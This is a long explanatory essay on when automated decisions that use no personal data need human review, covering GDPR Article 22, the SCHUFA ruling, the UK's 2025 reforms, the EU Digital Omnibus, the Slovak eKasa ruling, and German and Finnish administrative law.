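# When automated decisions that use no personal data need meaningful human review

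## What does data protection law require of automated decisions, and which does it leave out?

An automated decision is a consequential choice that software makes or largely determines. For example, a program may turn down a loan application, hold a container at a port, remove a seller's product from a marketplace, or cut power to part of a city when demand exceeds supply. Some of these programs apply rules that an engineer or official wrote in advance, and others apply statistical patterns derived from past cases. European lawmakers began to regulate such decisions in the 1970s. As a protection, they have repeatedly relied on having a person examine the case, either before the decision takes effect or after somebody objects to it.

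That protection is part of data protection law, which governs how organisations handle personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The law protects the people whom the data describe, but software also makes many decisions from data that describe no living person, such as the load on a substation, the composition of a shipment or a company's balance sheet.

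The central provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The United Kingdom kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22.

### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives only data subjects a right "not to be subject to" certain decisions. The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for the data subject or affect them to a similar degree.

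A data subject is a living person who is or could be identified from personal data, so companies, bridges and servers cannot be data subjects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the word broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the leading judgment on the article, which lawyers call the SCHUFA case after the credit agency involved. The judges relied on Recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and help explain them. Under that recital, a decision "may include a measure", and its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

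Most disputes are about whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, so an organisation can avoid it by adding a person, but the text does not specify how much that person has to do. A clerk who confirms every output unread performs a nominal review, which does not test the machine's output, and a rule that accepted such a review would protect nobody. The article mentions profiling as only one kind of automated processing. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their work, finances, health, reliability or movements.

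The decision must also have a legal effect or one of similar weight. A legal effect changes someone's legal position, as when an authority ends a benefit or a landlord's software terminates a lease. An effect of similar weight matters a good deal without changing that position. For example, nobody has a legal right to a bank loan, but a refusal can decide whether a family buys a house. An automated choice of which advertisement to show will usually not have an effect that serious.

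The CJEU read the provision as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if the person affected never complains, although the wording suggests a right that the person has to claim. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit, had already taken the same view as the court.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide safeguards that at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held in SCHUFA that these must include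 the same three. Article 22(4) adds a tighter limit for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

The rule began in France. Article 2 of the French data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human conduct on an automated profile of someone's personality, and barred public bodies and private firms from basing such decisions solely on one. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to all member states, covering automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Both laws were concerned with machines evaluating people, not with errors such as a mistaken customs code. The CJEU still explains Article 22 that way. In SCHUFA, it said the purpose was to protect individuals from the particular risks of automated processing of personal data,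 including discrimination.

### When a score is already the decision

Many organisations buy the automated part of a decision from another firm. The supplier computes a score and the buyer acts on it, so each can say the other made the decision.

A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA predicts how likely a person is to repay from the past behaviour of a group of people with comparable characteristics. OQ asked to see her data and to have some entries erased that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She then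 went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

SCHUFA's position has some merit, since calculating a probability is not the same as refusing a loan. But the Wiesbaden court saw that if only the bank makes a decision, OQ cannot get an explanation of the logic behind her score. SCHUFA would not have to give one, because it made no decision, and the bank could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap in protection and encourage firms to circumvent Article 22. It held that where a score plays a determining role in the lender's choice, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22, and is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

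The holding rests on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the automation and the importance of credit were undisputed; the hard question was whether a score counts as a decision, and the CJEU answered it using the referring court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the score. The same score could therefore be a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it but only advice when it goes to a bank that weighs it against an interview and three years of accounts, and the scoring firm may not know which kind of bank its client is.

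Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had described the wider problem two years earlier in an article called *Is that your final decision?*. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed it for the online law journal Jotwell, pointed out that automation early in a process can have effects far outside the scope of Article 22, which concerns the final decision. If a model estimates how much a customer is willing to pay and a human sets the insurance premium after seeing that estimate, Article 22 does not apply because a human made the final decision. SCHUFA closes part of this gap, for cases where the human almost always follows the model's output. Binns and Veale also noticed that a process can have human input that doesn't extend to everyone in it. For example, a recruiter may read every application on a shortlist that software has drawn up but never see the applicants the software rejected.

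### The British version

The UK Parliament replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. They have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A supplies the definition that the EU text lacks. Under this definition, a decision counts as solely automated unless a human played a meaningful part in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, though the UK regulator has criteria for it. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on whether particular kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement.

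The larger change is the end of the general prohibition for ordinary personal data. A British lender or employer may now let software alone take a significant decision without having to justify it by contract, law or consent, so long as it has some lawful basis for using the data. Whenever such a decision rests even partly on personal data, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it, let them make representations, give them a way to get human intervention, and let them contest the result. Such decisions are still prohibited when they use sensitive data, with exceptions for explicit consent and for certain decisions in the substantial public interest. They are also prohibited where the decision-maker's lawful basis is Article 6(1)(ea), a new ground for a list of interests that Parliament has recognised in advance.

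A person in Manchester now has less protection than one in Munich when the organisation making the decision could not have used any of the three exceptions to the prohibition. By contrast, a Munich bank that relies on the contract exception already lets software decide first and offers human review afterwards, and the British rules require everybody to offer that review.

In both the EU and the UK, the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so once a human has taken a meaningful part, the person affected loses the specific right to ask for human review later. What counts as "meaningful" therefore matters a good deal. An organisation that can pass off a nominal review as a real one avoids the prohibition in the EU and the safeguards in the UK, and leaves the person worse off than if there had been no review at all.

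The 2025 Act has a second, much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision counts as entirely automated under this test only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in but never did.

### Prior review, review on request and supervision

These provisions involve humans in ways that are easy to run together.

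In a prior review, a human examines the individual case before the decision takes effect. Article 22(1) pushes organisations towards prior review without requiring it. A bank with no exception to rely on, for example, must either involve a person in the decision or stop making it. Prior review takes the same effort for every case, contested or not, and delays them all.

In a review on request, a human re-examines an automated decision after the affected party objects. Article 22(3) of the GDPR and Article 22C of the UK version both provide for it. It costs far less than reviewing every decision, because most people never object. But it depends on the person knowing that software made the decision and having time to fight it, and it comes too late to prevent immediate harm.

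Supervision means that a human watches a system and can intervene or stop it, without examining each decision. Article 22 does not rely on it. An operator who monitors a lending system's hourly refusal rate takes no part in refusing any particular applicant, so on the natural reading each refusal is still solely automated. The EU AI Act relies mainly on supervision. The British test for the intelligence services comes close to accepting it too, since someone who can stop the system has an opportunity to influence the outcome.

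Not every rule fits one of these forms. Under the 2025 Act, British police forces may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review happens without anyone having to request it, and nobody outside the force need know about it.

### Four classes of decision outside the rule

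Article 22 applies to a decision only if all of the article's elements are present. Besides decisions in which a human took part and decisions too trivial to matter, it leaves out four classes of decisions that software may make alone, with serious consequences.

Of the automated decisions that data protection law leaves out, those about legal persons are the most numerous and probably involve the most money. A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as having rights and duties of its own. Recital 14 of the GDPR excludes data concerning legal persons from the regulation, including a company's name, legal form and contact details. Suppose that OQ had been a limited company with forty employees. A credit agency scores it, a bank follows the score, as banks nearly always do, and the company cannot pay its suppliers. The CJEU examined the same mechanism in SCHUFA,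 and the loss here may well be larger. Article 22 does not protect the company, so any right to a hearing or to reasons has to come from other law.

Decisions about things and places lack a data subject for a different reason, since they are not about any person or organization. For example, grid software may disconnect a district for two hours to keep the rest of the network from failing. It works from frequency, voltage and load, and its output is the name of a feeder line. Everyone in the district loses power, including a patient who depends on a ventilator at home, but the utility has processed no information about her. If the utility instead chose individual smart meters to switch off by customer account, it would be processing personal data and Article 22 could apply, even though the patient would lose power either way.

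Data protection law also leaves out decisions about groups that are based only on anonymous data. For example, a transport authority's planning model may withdraw a night bus based on ticket counts that no one can trace back to a passenger. The cleaners who used the bus then have a worse journey to work or lose their jobs, but none of them is identifiable in the data. Hildebrandt's review helps to locate the boundary. A statistical pattern about people who share a characteristic is often not personal data in itself, but Article 22 applies when someone uses the pattern to make a decision about an individual whom it singles out. The article therefore covers a lender who uses such a pattern to refuse a particular applicant, but not a planner who uses it to redraw the timetable.

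The last category is actions that software takes on other systems. For example, a software agent, a program that chooses its own steps to complete a task, might maintain a company's servers. It classifies a network port as unsafe and closes it, and a hospital supplier's ordering system stops working. The decision was about a configuration file. The server may well hold personal data, and the GDPR will govern how the company stores and secures them, but closing a port does not evaluate anyone or have a legal effect on anyone. It is not obvious that the word "decision", as lawyers have used it since 1978, covers this action.

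These classes have little in common except that none involves a data subject. The company in the first can complain, hire a lawyer and explain what the bank got wrong. No one objects to the closed port until orders fail to arrive. Data protection law mostly offers a right to human review on request, which would suit the company fairly well but do very little about the port.

### Cases on the boundary

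The line between personal and other data looks clean in a definition. In practice it runs through the middle of ordinary commercial files.

A sole trader's business is not legally separate from her, so information about the business is information about her, and she is a data subject. Her neighbour sells the same goods through a limited company of which he is the only shareholder and employee. If a marketplace's software removes both listings on the same evidence, she may be able to invoke Article 22, but he cannot as far as the decision concerns his company. The exclusion of companies is not quite absolute. In *Volker und Markus Schecke*, a 2010 judgment on the publication of farm subsidies, the CJEU allowed legal persons to claim data protection rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights in so far as their official title identifies a natural person. That is hard to reconcile with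 Recital 14, which expressly excludes the name of a company. Even on the more generous view, a trader who names his company after himself would be better protected than one who calls it Northern Lamps, for no obvious reason.

When a company file names a director, her name and anything in the file about her conduct are personal data. The CJEU held in *Manni*, a 2017 case about an Italian company register, that such information is personal data even when it concerns a professional activity. The GDPR therefore applies to the file, and the director can ask what it contains and have errors corrected, but Article 22 may not apply to a decision based on it. For example, software might exclude a construction firm from a tender because its records confuse a director with someone of the same name who has a conviction. The legal effect falls on the firm, but the director could argue that the exclusion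 affects her as significantly as a legal effect would, since the firm may dismiss her and others may hear of it. That argument is reasonable and could succeed. But the firm's chance of a human review would then depend on whether the mistake was about a person, because nobody could make the same argument if the software had misread the firm's turnover.

The hardest case concerns data that one holder can link to a person and another cannot. Pseudonymisation can produce such data by removing direct identifiers while somebody keeps the means to restore them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),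 who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told people about this recipient. The dispute reached the CJEU, which ruled in September 2025 (*EDPS v SRB*, C-413/23 P). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the ruling means that the same data may be personal for one organisation, and for the contractors who process them on its behalf, but not for an independent recipient that has no means reasonably likely to identify anyone.

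This seems to reopen the gap in protection that the CJEU described in SCHUFA. An independent scoring firm might receive only coded records, compute a score for each code and send the scores back to a lender, who holds the key. The lender processes personal data and falls under Article 22. The scoring firm, if it truly cannot identify anyone, may not be processing personal data at all. It would then not have to explain its logic to the people it scores, and the lender would not have the information to explain it either. A court might well reject this reasoning. It could treat the firm as the lender's contractor, or find that scores returned to the lender relate to identifiable people all along. But the argument is available, and those who build scoring systems have the most reason to use it.

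### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. Two of its proposed changes to the GDPR concern automated decisions.

One of the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR concerned the definition of personal data in Article 4(1). Information would not be personal data for a given organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. Another change would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of circumstances in which an organisation may take one. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions stayed much the same, but the new wording would matter in doubtful cases, because courts read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly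 and have less reason to read a list of permissions that way.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, retreated from both changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval that their first compromise text, from February 2026, appeared to drop the new definition and the changes to the structure of Article 22. A second text followed in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the explanatory note to that text, states that the definition of personal data would stay as it is. A new Article 29a would move some of the existing recitals on identifiability into the binding part of the law and have the European Data Protection Board issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying a person. The April text again amended Article 22, but kept the prohibition, the right and all three exceptions.

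The rest of the Commission's idea went into a recital about contracts. The contract exception applies only where an automated decision is "necessary", and on a strict reading it never is, since a bank could always pay someone to read the application. Under the April version of Recital 38, a decision should be able to count as necessary even if a person could have made it. This could turn out to have the greatest practical effect of any change in the package. Lenders, insurers and online sellers could let software decide first with less legal risk, and their customers would get review on request where a strict reading might have given them review before the decision.

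The Cyprus Presidency, which then chaired the Council's talks, put forward another revision of the text at a meeting on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The member states' ambassadors considered a further compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026.

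Accounts of the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus disagree about how it treats the definition of personal data. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council had kept the existing definition. Rijo (2026) described a "relative" definition backed by a new article on pseudonymisation in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, relaying criticism from the privacy group noyb, says the member states are narrowing the definition, so that user IDs, tracking IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR.

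These reports can largely be reconciled. The words of Article 4(1) stay, and a new article, which Lewis Silkin numbers 25a, adds the approach of *EDPS v SRB*, under which whether data is personal depends on who holds it. Those who think the CJEU had already settled the matter see the article as codifying existing law, while critics see a large exemption because they expect companies to judge for themselves whether they can identify people. If noyb's reading is right, the consequence for automated decisions is considerable, because a platform that suspends "user 88412" or quotes that user a higher price could claim that its decision concerned no identifiable person.

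It is less clear whether the October position kept the April wording of Article 22. White's account of the GDPR changes does not mention the article. Other parts of the text did change in between. The April note deleted a proposed provision on using personal data for AI, and according to noyb, the October text restores it under a new number.

None of these changes is law. Rijo reports that the European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments before it and can't begin negotiating with the Council until it adopts a position. Every version of the amendments to the definition of personal data and to Article 22 concerns how far to protect data subjects, and none would extend that protection to a company, a district or a server.

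## Do the reasons for involving a human still hold when no personal data are used?

Whether a company should be able to demand human review depends on its purpose. A company has as good a claim as anyone to review meant to catch mistakes, but no obvious claim to review meant to spare people the indignity of being judged by a machine.

We can test the five main reasons for involving a human with one example. Suppose a company with sixty employees makes chilled soup. The food authority's software rejects the renewal of its operating licence because the cold store was too warm on nine days in March, so the plant has to close on Friday. The file contains sensor readings, laboratory results and floor plans, but nothing about any living person.

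### Respect for the person judged

The argument from respect holds that people are responsible agents with their own view of how others ought to treat them, and that decisions about them should give them a chance to take part. Software can process what someone submits but cannot listen to them, so a person has to. Lord Reed explained the value of fair procedure in much the same terms in *Osborne v Parole Board*, a 2013 case about prisoners' hearings. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, a 2025 lecture by UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales, uses that explanation to show how a legal rule puts a deeper value into effect.

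The argument against letting software pass judgment on people assumes that they have a view of themselves that it can disregard. The soup company has no such view, and a refusal cannot humiliate it. The people behind it do have one, and the owner may have spent twenty years building the business, while sixty workers depend on it for their wages. But the software has not judged the workers. A woman who loses her job because the authority closed the plant is in much the same position as a school cook who loses hers because the government cut the budget for school meals. Both have suffered a serious harm, but few people would say that ministers owed the cook an individual hearing.

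The effects on the owner, the workers and the customers determine how much harm a decision does. That harm is a strong reason to get the decision right, by whatever means works best, but it doesn't show that a human has to make it. The exception is a firm that is one person in all but name, where the argument from respect applies to the owner in full. If she makes the soup herself, a refusal for poor hygiene is a judgment on her work, and it matters little to her that the licence is in the company's name.

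### Correction of errors

The argument from error holds if the software gets some cases wrong and a human reviewer catches more mistakes than they introduce. Neither condition depends on personal data, so the argument still applies in principle. Whether it holds in practice depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how many they introduce.

Suppose the authority decides 10,000 applications a year and the software gets 200 wrong. Reviewers who examine every case and catch half of the mistakes correct 100 decisions. If they also wrongly reverse one in a hundred of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add 98 new mistakes, and the authority has paid for 10,000 reviews to gain two correct decisions. Review on request does much better, because companies mostly object when they think something has gone wrong. If 300 object and the software was wrong about 100 of them, reviewers with the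 same error rates correct 50 decisions and wrongly reverse two. These figures are invented, and how many mistakes real reviewers catch is an empirical question, but the comparison holds for a wide range of figures.

The information available to the reviewer also matters. Suppose the cold-store sensor spent those nine days in March on a technician's bench. An inspector who studies only the readings that the software used will confirm the refusal, but could find out where the sensor was within minutes by calling the plant.

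Some mistakes lie in the method and affect every case. Sales cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare, which wrongly assumed that claimants earned their income evenly across reporting periods. The government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people. An official who accepted this assumption would have kept approving incorrect debts. Finding such a fault requires testing the method on cases where the right answer is known.

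### Circumstances the rule did not foresee

Now suppose that the sensor worked and the cold store really was warm, because the company had emptied it for cleaning. The software correctly applied the temperature rule to accurate readings, but the rule exists to keep food safe and there was no food. The argument for involving a human is that no rule anticipates everything, that a person who understands a rule's purpose can recognise when applying it doesn't serve that purpose, and that this person can decide differently. The first two premises hold whether the decision is about a cold store or a person.

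The last premise often fails, for a reason unrelated to data. In *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), which Sales discusses, the Court of Appeal considered Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. To make the monthly calculation easy to automate, the regulations counted wages in the period when claimants received them. Claimants whose payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday sometimes received two salaries in one period, and their benefit for that period fell sharply. The court held the arrangement irrational. A clerk looking at one of these files would probably have seen the problem at once, but could not have corrected it because the regulations fixed the calculation.

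A human can therefore help the soup company only if licensing law gives the official some discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful outcomes. This is a good reason to limit automation where officials have discretion, as some legal systems do.

### Someone answerable

Public bodies can close businesses and impose fines, so somebody must be able to explain each such decision and face the consequences if it was unlawful. That has to be a human, because software can't do either. But the human doesn't have to make or even approve the decision, though people often conclude that they do. The head of the food authority can answer for the software in the way she already answers for junior inspectors whose cases she has never seen.

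English lawyers have a particular reason to look for an individual. Sales explains that English public law developed without a concept of the state as a legal actor and directed its remedies at particular officials. Austrian courts have reached a similar position in a different way. Jančát (2025), in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States*, reports that since the 1980s they have required the responsible authority to have a decisive influence on how a computer-supported decision is made. Unless a special law provides otherwise, an authority may not issue a fully automated decision, but it may issue a machine-produced decision if an authorised person approves sending it.

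Approval can amount to very little, though. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan to have software draft unemployment benefit rulings from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee signs the draft if he agrees with it and revises it if he doesn't. The plan is meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, so the claimant would get a decision signed by someone who had probably not read the transcript. If the referee did revise the draft, the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

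The soup company has as strong an interest in accountability as any individual. An office that is legally responsible for the system, can correct it and has to pay for wrongful closures would serve that interest better than a human reviewer's signature on the decision.

### Someone to argue with

A company usually knows things about its own plant that the authority doesn't. It can use that knowledge only if it learns why the decision went against it and can present its evidence to someone who understands that evidence and can change the outcome. This argument for human review is, if anything, stronger for companies than for individuals, because a company can supply technical evidence such as an engineer's explanation and a calibration certificate.

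The next step in the traditional argument is that only a human can understand an objection. This is less certain than it used to be, because the Nevada software is supposed to read hearing transcripts, and a licensing authority could presumably have a program read the soup company's letter too. But the program cannot make a decision that the authority has not given it the power to make. If the form has no box for "the sensor was on a bench", someone with authority has to accept that this should count. The reason therefore still holds, mainly as an argument for review on request.

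To argue against a decision, a person also needs to know the reasons for it. Jančát cites a 1985 judgment in which Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that, where the law requires reasons, the limits of the automated system do not excuse poor ones.

### The Slovak ruling on risk scores for traders

The Slovak Constitutional Court dealt with several of these arguments in a case about businesses. Its ruling of 10 November 2021 in case PL. ÚS 25/2019, *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021), concerned eKasa, a system of tills that send every receipt to the tax administration's central database at the time of sale. The system is meant to reduce losses of value added tax (VAT). Each record combines the seller's tax number with the goods, price, place and time. The court observed that the data also show when each shop opens, how many customers it has and which products sell best.

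Thirty-three members of parliament challenged the law in 2019. They argued that collecting the seller's tax number and a "unique identifier" for the buyer, such as a loyalty card number, was disproportionate and lacked safeguards against misuse, and they warned that the state could build profiles from the data. The tax administration then told the court that it was already linking the receipts to other databases to rate each trader's risk. Officials used the ratings in their inspection work. A commentary from the University of Antwerp identifies the scoring program as AIS-R, a machine-learning model that predicts the risk of VAT fraud.

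The court struck down only the clause on the buyer's identifier and refused the rest of the petition. The Antwerp commentary goes too far in saying that the judges found the use of eKasa as such incompatible with the constitution. But the court took a strict view of risk scores in its reasoning. It said that automated assessment of people from blanket data collection interferes with their right to control information about themselves, even if nothing further happens to them, and therefore needs a basis in statute. The eKasa law did not mention scoring, and a "silent law" could not authorise it, so managers in the tax administration had no power to introduce it on their own. Saving public money was not a sufficient justification either.

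The Slovak Constitutional Court based its ruling on the fact that software evaluated people using their personal data. It made no difference that officials, not the software, decided whom to inspect, so the ruling reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the University of Antwerp commentary, tax audits usually involve small human steps after the score, such as drafting an audit plan, and these steps take the case outside Article 22 however little they change the outcome. When explaining why parliament had to approve such systems, the judges also remarked that officials would often fail to correct the result.

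The court asked parliament for three kinds of safeguard, in the translation given in husovec.eu's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*:

- **Transparency.** People must be able to find out that the state assesses them automatically, how far, and with what consequences. An authority that buys its software cannot refuse access to the necessary information by pointing to the supplier's trade secrets.
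- **Individual protection.** People must have effective ways to defend themselves against errors. The court mentioned appeals, correction of the inputs or criteria, and access to the logic of the decision, and left the choice to parliament.
- **Collective supervision.** Independent bodies must examine the system before and after it goes into use, for example through audits and checks on samples of decisions. They need the power to have faults corrected and, as a last resort, to have the system stopped.

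The court put considerable weight on collective supervision and did not ask for an official to re-examine every score. It reasoned that individuals should not have to keep correcting the administration's systematic failures through their own cases. The same problem arose in Robodebt, and the court's answer to it doesn't depend on who is being scored.

The Slovak Constitutional Court held that legal persons have some constitutional protection against the systematic collection of their data, but less than people do, especially where the right concerns human dignity. The traders in this case included both people and companies, and the law did not separate them, so the court applied the higher standard to all. A soup company scored under a law that covered only companies could not count on that higher standard. The court added that the constitution's data protection clauses would not apply to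 an assessment without personal data, but that other clauses still could, such as the right to a fair trial and the ban on unequal treatment (husovec.eu).

Parliament has been slow to respond. Jančát found in 2025 that Slovak law still provided for no fully automated administrative proceedings.

### The case against requiring a human

Many governments have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review important decisions by AI. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists Canada, China, the EU and the United States among them. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had already complained in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), an article about decisions by the state, that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely. In a sympathetic review, *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese reports that Huq finds every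 possible justification for the right inadequate. Huq would prefer a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Coglianese adds that the public may eventually ask for decisions by AI.

The soup company has reasons to agree. One inspector may refuse a licence on readings that another would let pass. Sales concedes that an official who handles many cases can't check her reasoning against all the earlier decisions, and that people sometimes act on a whim without knowing it. Review also costs money. At one hour for each of 10,000 applications, the authority would need about six more full-time staff, and companies with nothing wrong would have to wait too. And if officials would get 500 applications wrong where the software gets 200 wrong, requiring officials to decide would give 300 more companies a wrong answer.

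Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the general argument that people are so flawed that machines should take over. They say it overlooks how complicated decisions about human beings are, since these involve special emotional and moral considerations. That objection is serious for decisions about parole or child custody, but much weaker when the question is whether a cold store was kept cold enough. Huq's position is therefore stronger for companies than for the individuals he was writing about.

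The company could better reply that the software has to be as good as its owner claims. Sales pairs each benefit of automation with a risk. A program that applies the same rule to everyone is consistent, but if the rule is unlawful, applying it breaks the law on a massive scale. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that the force had never satisfied itself that the program was free of unacceptable racial bias. The court treated this as a breach of public bodies' legal duty to have regard to equality. That duty would not help a soup company, though Sales expects judges to fill more of the gaps in legislation. They will fill them only in part, because an English court reviewing an official decision generally considers whether it was lawful and reasonable, and does not decide for itself whether the sensor was working.

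Most of Huq's argument is against replacing software with a person. It is weaker against letting the software decide first and having a person review the decision if the company objects, because the company still gets the software's speed and consistency whenever it accepts the result.

### Where a person is needed and where something else would do

The soup company needs a person to consider evidence that nobody planned for and to depart from the rule where the law allows it. One review on request can do both if it happens before Friday. An appeal that takes eight months comes too late for a plant that has had to close. Testing and sample checks are a better remedy for faults in the method, and an office can be held accountable without such a review if it gives reasons and is liable for its mistakes. Respect is a separate reason to involve a human only where the company is really one person.

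Objections will not reveal every error. A company that wrongly receives a licence has no reason to complain, and the customers who eat its soup do not know about the decision. Only testing, sample checks or a human who reviews decisions without waiting for an objection will protect them.

The balance of reasons changes when nobody can object in time. When grid software cuts power to a district, a patient on a ventilator cannot object first. Her ventilator is the unforeseen circumstance, and a person has to think of it when the utility draws up the order of disconnection. Passengers of a cancelled night bus can be heard as a group, through a consultation before the timetable changes. When an agent closes a port on a server, respect does not apply to the server, and there is usually nobody to argue with at the time. Prior testing, a log of the agent's actions and a quick way to reverse them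 would address most of the remaining reasons for involving a person, as long as someone is responsible for reading the log.

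## What must public authorities do when software decides about a company?

Administrative law governs how public authorities make decisions, and it mostly applies regardless of the data they use. A food authority that refuses a licence has to follow much the same procedure for a sole trader as for a company with sixty employees. Several countries have put rules on automated decisions into this general law, so companies get some of the protection they lack under Article 22 of the GDPR.

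The rules differ mainly in when a human must be involved. In Germany, this is usually when the decision involves discretion, and at Finnish Customs it is when the customer's claim might be rejected. Austrian officials have to approve every decision before it goes out, though their government wants to replace that approval with a right to object. In Canada, it depends on a risk score, which departments calculate by filling in a questionnaire.

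### Germany

Since January 2017, Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue an administrative act entirely by machine. An administrative act is a binding ruling on a particular case, such as a licence, a fee notice or an order to close a plant. Section 35a sets two conditions (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). A legal provision must permit full automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A margin of judgement is latitude in applying a vague statutory term, and the courts review its use only in part. The section does not mention personal data and applies equally to people and companies.

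Suppose the soup company's plant were in Germany. If the statute requires the authority to refuse renewal after seven warm days, software could make that decision under Section 35a, provided another provision authorizes it. If the authority may refuse but doesn't have to, an official must decide, because she could still grant renewal after considering that the cold store was empty at the time.

It gives less protection to a company whose sensor was lying on a technician's bench, because the facts can be wrong even when the law leaves no choice. Section 24 of the same Act separately requires an authority that uses automatic means to consider facts the company reports, if they matter to the case and the automatic procedure would not have found them.

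Gesetze-Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, lets the regional broadcaster automatically issue notices for the broadcasting fee, which German businesses pay as well as households. It repeats the condition about discretion and judgement.

Most German states have adopted section 35a, according to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024), but tax and social security law follow a looser rule. In those fields, software may decide a case unless there is a reason for an official to handle it, and the administration itself chooses whether to automate fully. Guckelberger describes both fields as particularly suited to automation.

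Under Germany's Fiscal Code, a taxpayer can give the tax office a reason to involve an official by filling in a part of the tax return set aside for information that an official should look at. A company that has treated an unusual lease in an arguable way can therefore have a human examine it before the tax office decides. But this helps only taxpayers who know that their case is unusual. For the rest, the Code requires the risk software to select some returns at random for officials to review, in addition to those it flags.

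### An importer at Finnish Customs

Finland gave automated decisions a general legal basis on 1 May 2023, mainly through a new chapter of its Administrative Procedure Act. Authorities may automate a decision if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration or if an official has already carried out that consideration.

Finnish Customs applies these rules on a large scale. It issued about 3.76 million decisions in 2022, and software made 96% of them. If officials spent five minutes on each of those 3.6 million decisions, they would need 300,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 180 people. The software follows rules that people wrote in advance, and Customs does not use machine learning.

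When a company in Turku starts to fill in the customs declaration for 2,000 desk lamps it is importing from outside the EU, for example, Customs tells it if software can decide the case. The company declares what the goods are, where they come from and what they are worth, and enters a commodity code that helps determine the duty. Unless a risk criterion or a random check sends the case to an official, the software accepts the declaration, releases the lamps and issues a customs clearance decision without anyone at Customs looking at the file.

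If the lamps appear to belong under a different code with a higher duty, Customs does not accept the declaration, and an official has to hear the company and issue the decision. Customs does not let software impose sanctions either.

The Finnish Act is less strict than this. It requires a way to request administrative review where an automated decision goes against the customer or concerns another party, which implies that software may sometimes decide against the customer. Customs has chosen to leave nearly all refusals to officials, except that software may reject a request to invalidate an import declaration before clearance and may close a case when the customer has missed a deadline. A customer whose case has lapsed cannot ask for a review but can submit a new declaration.

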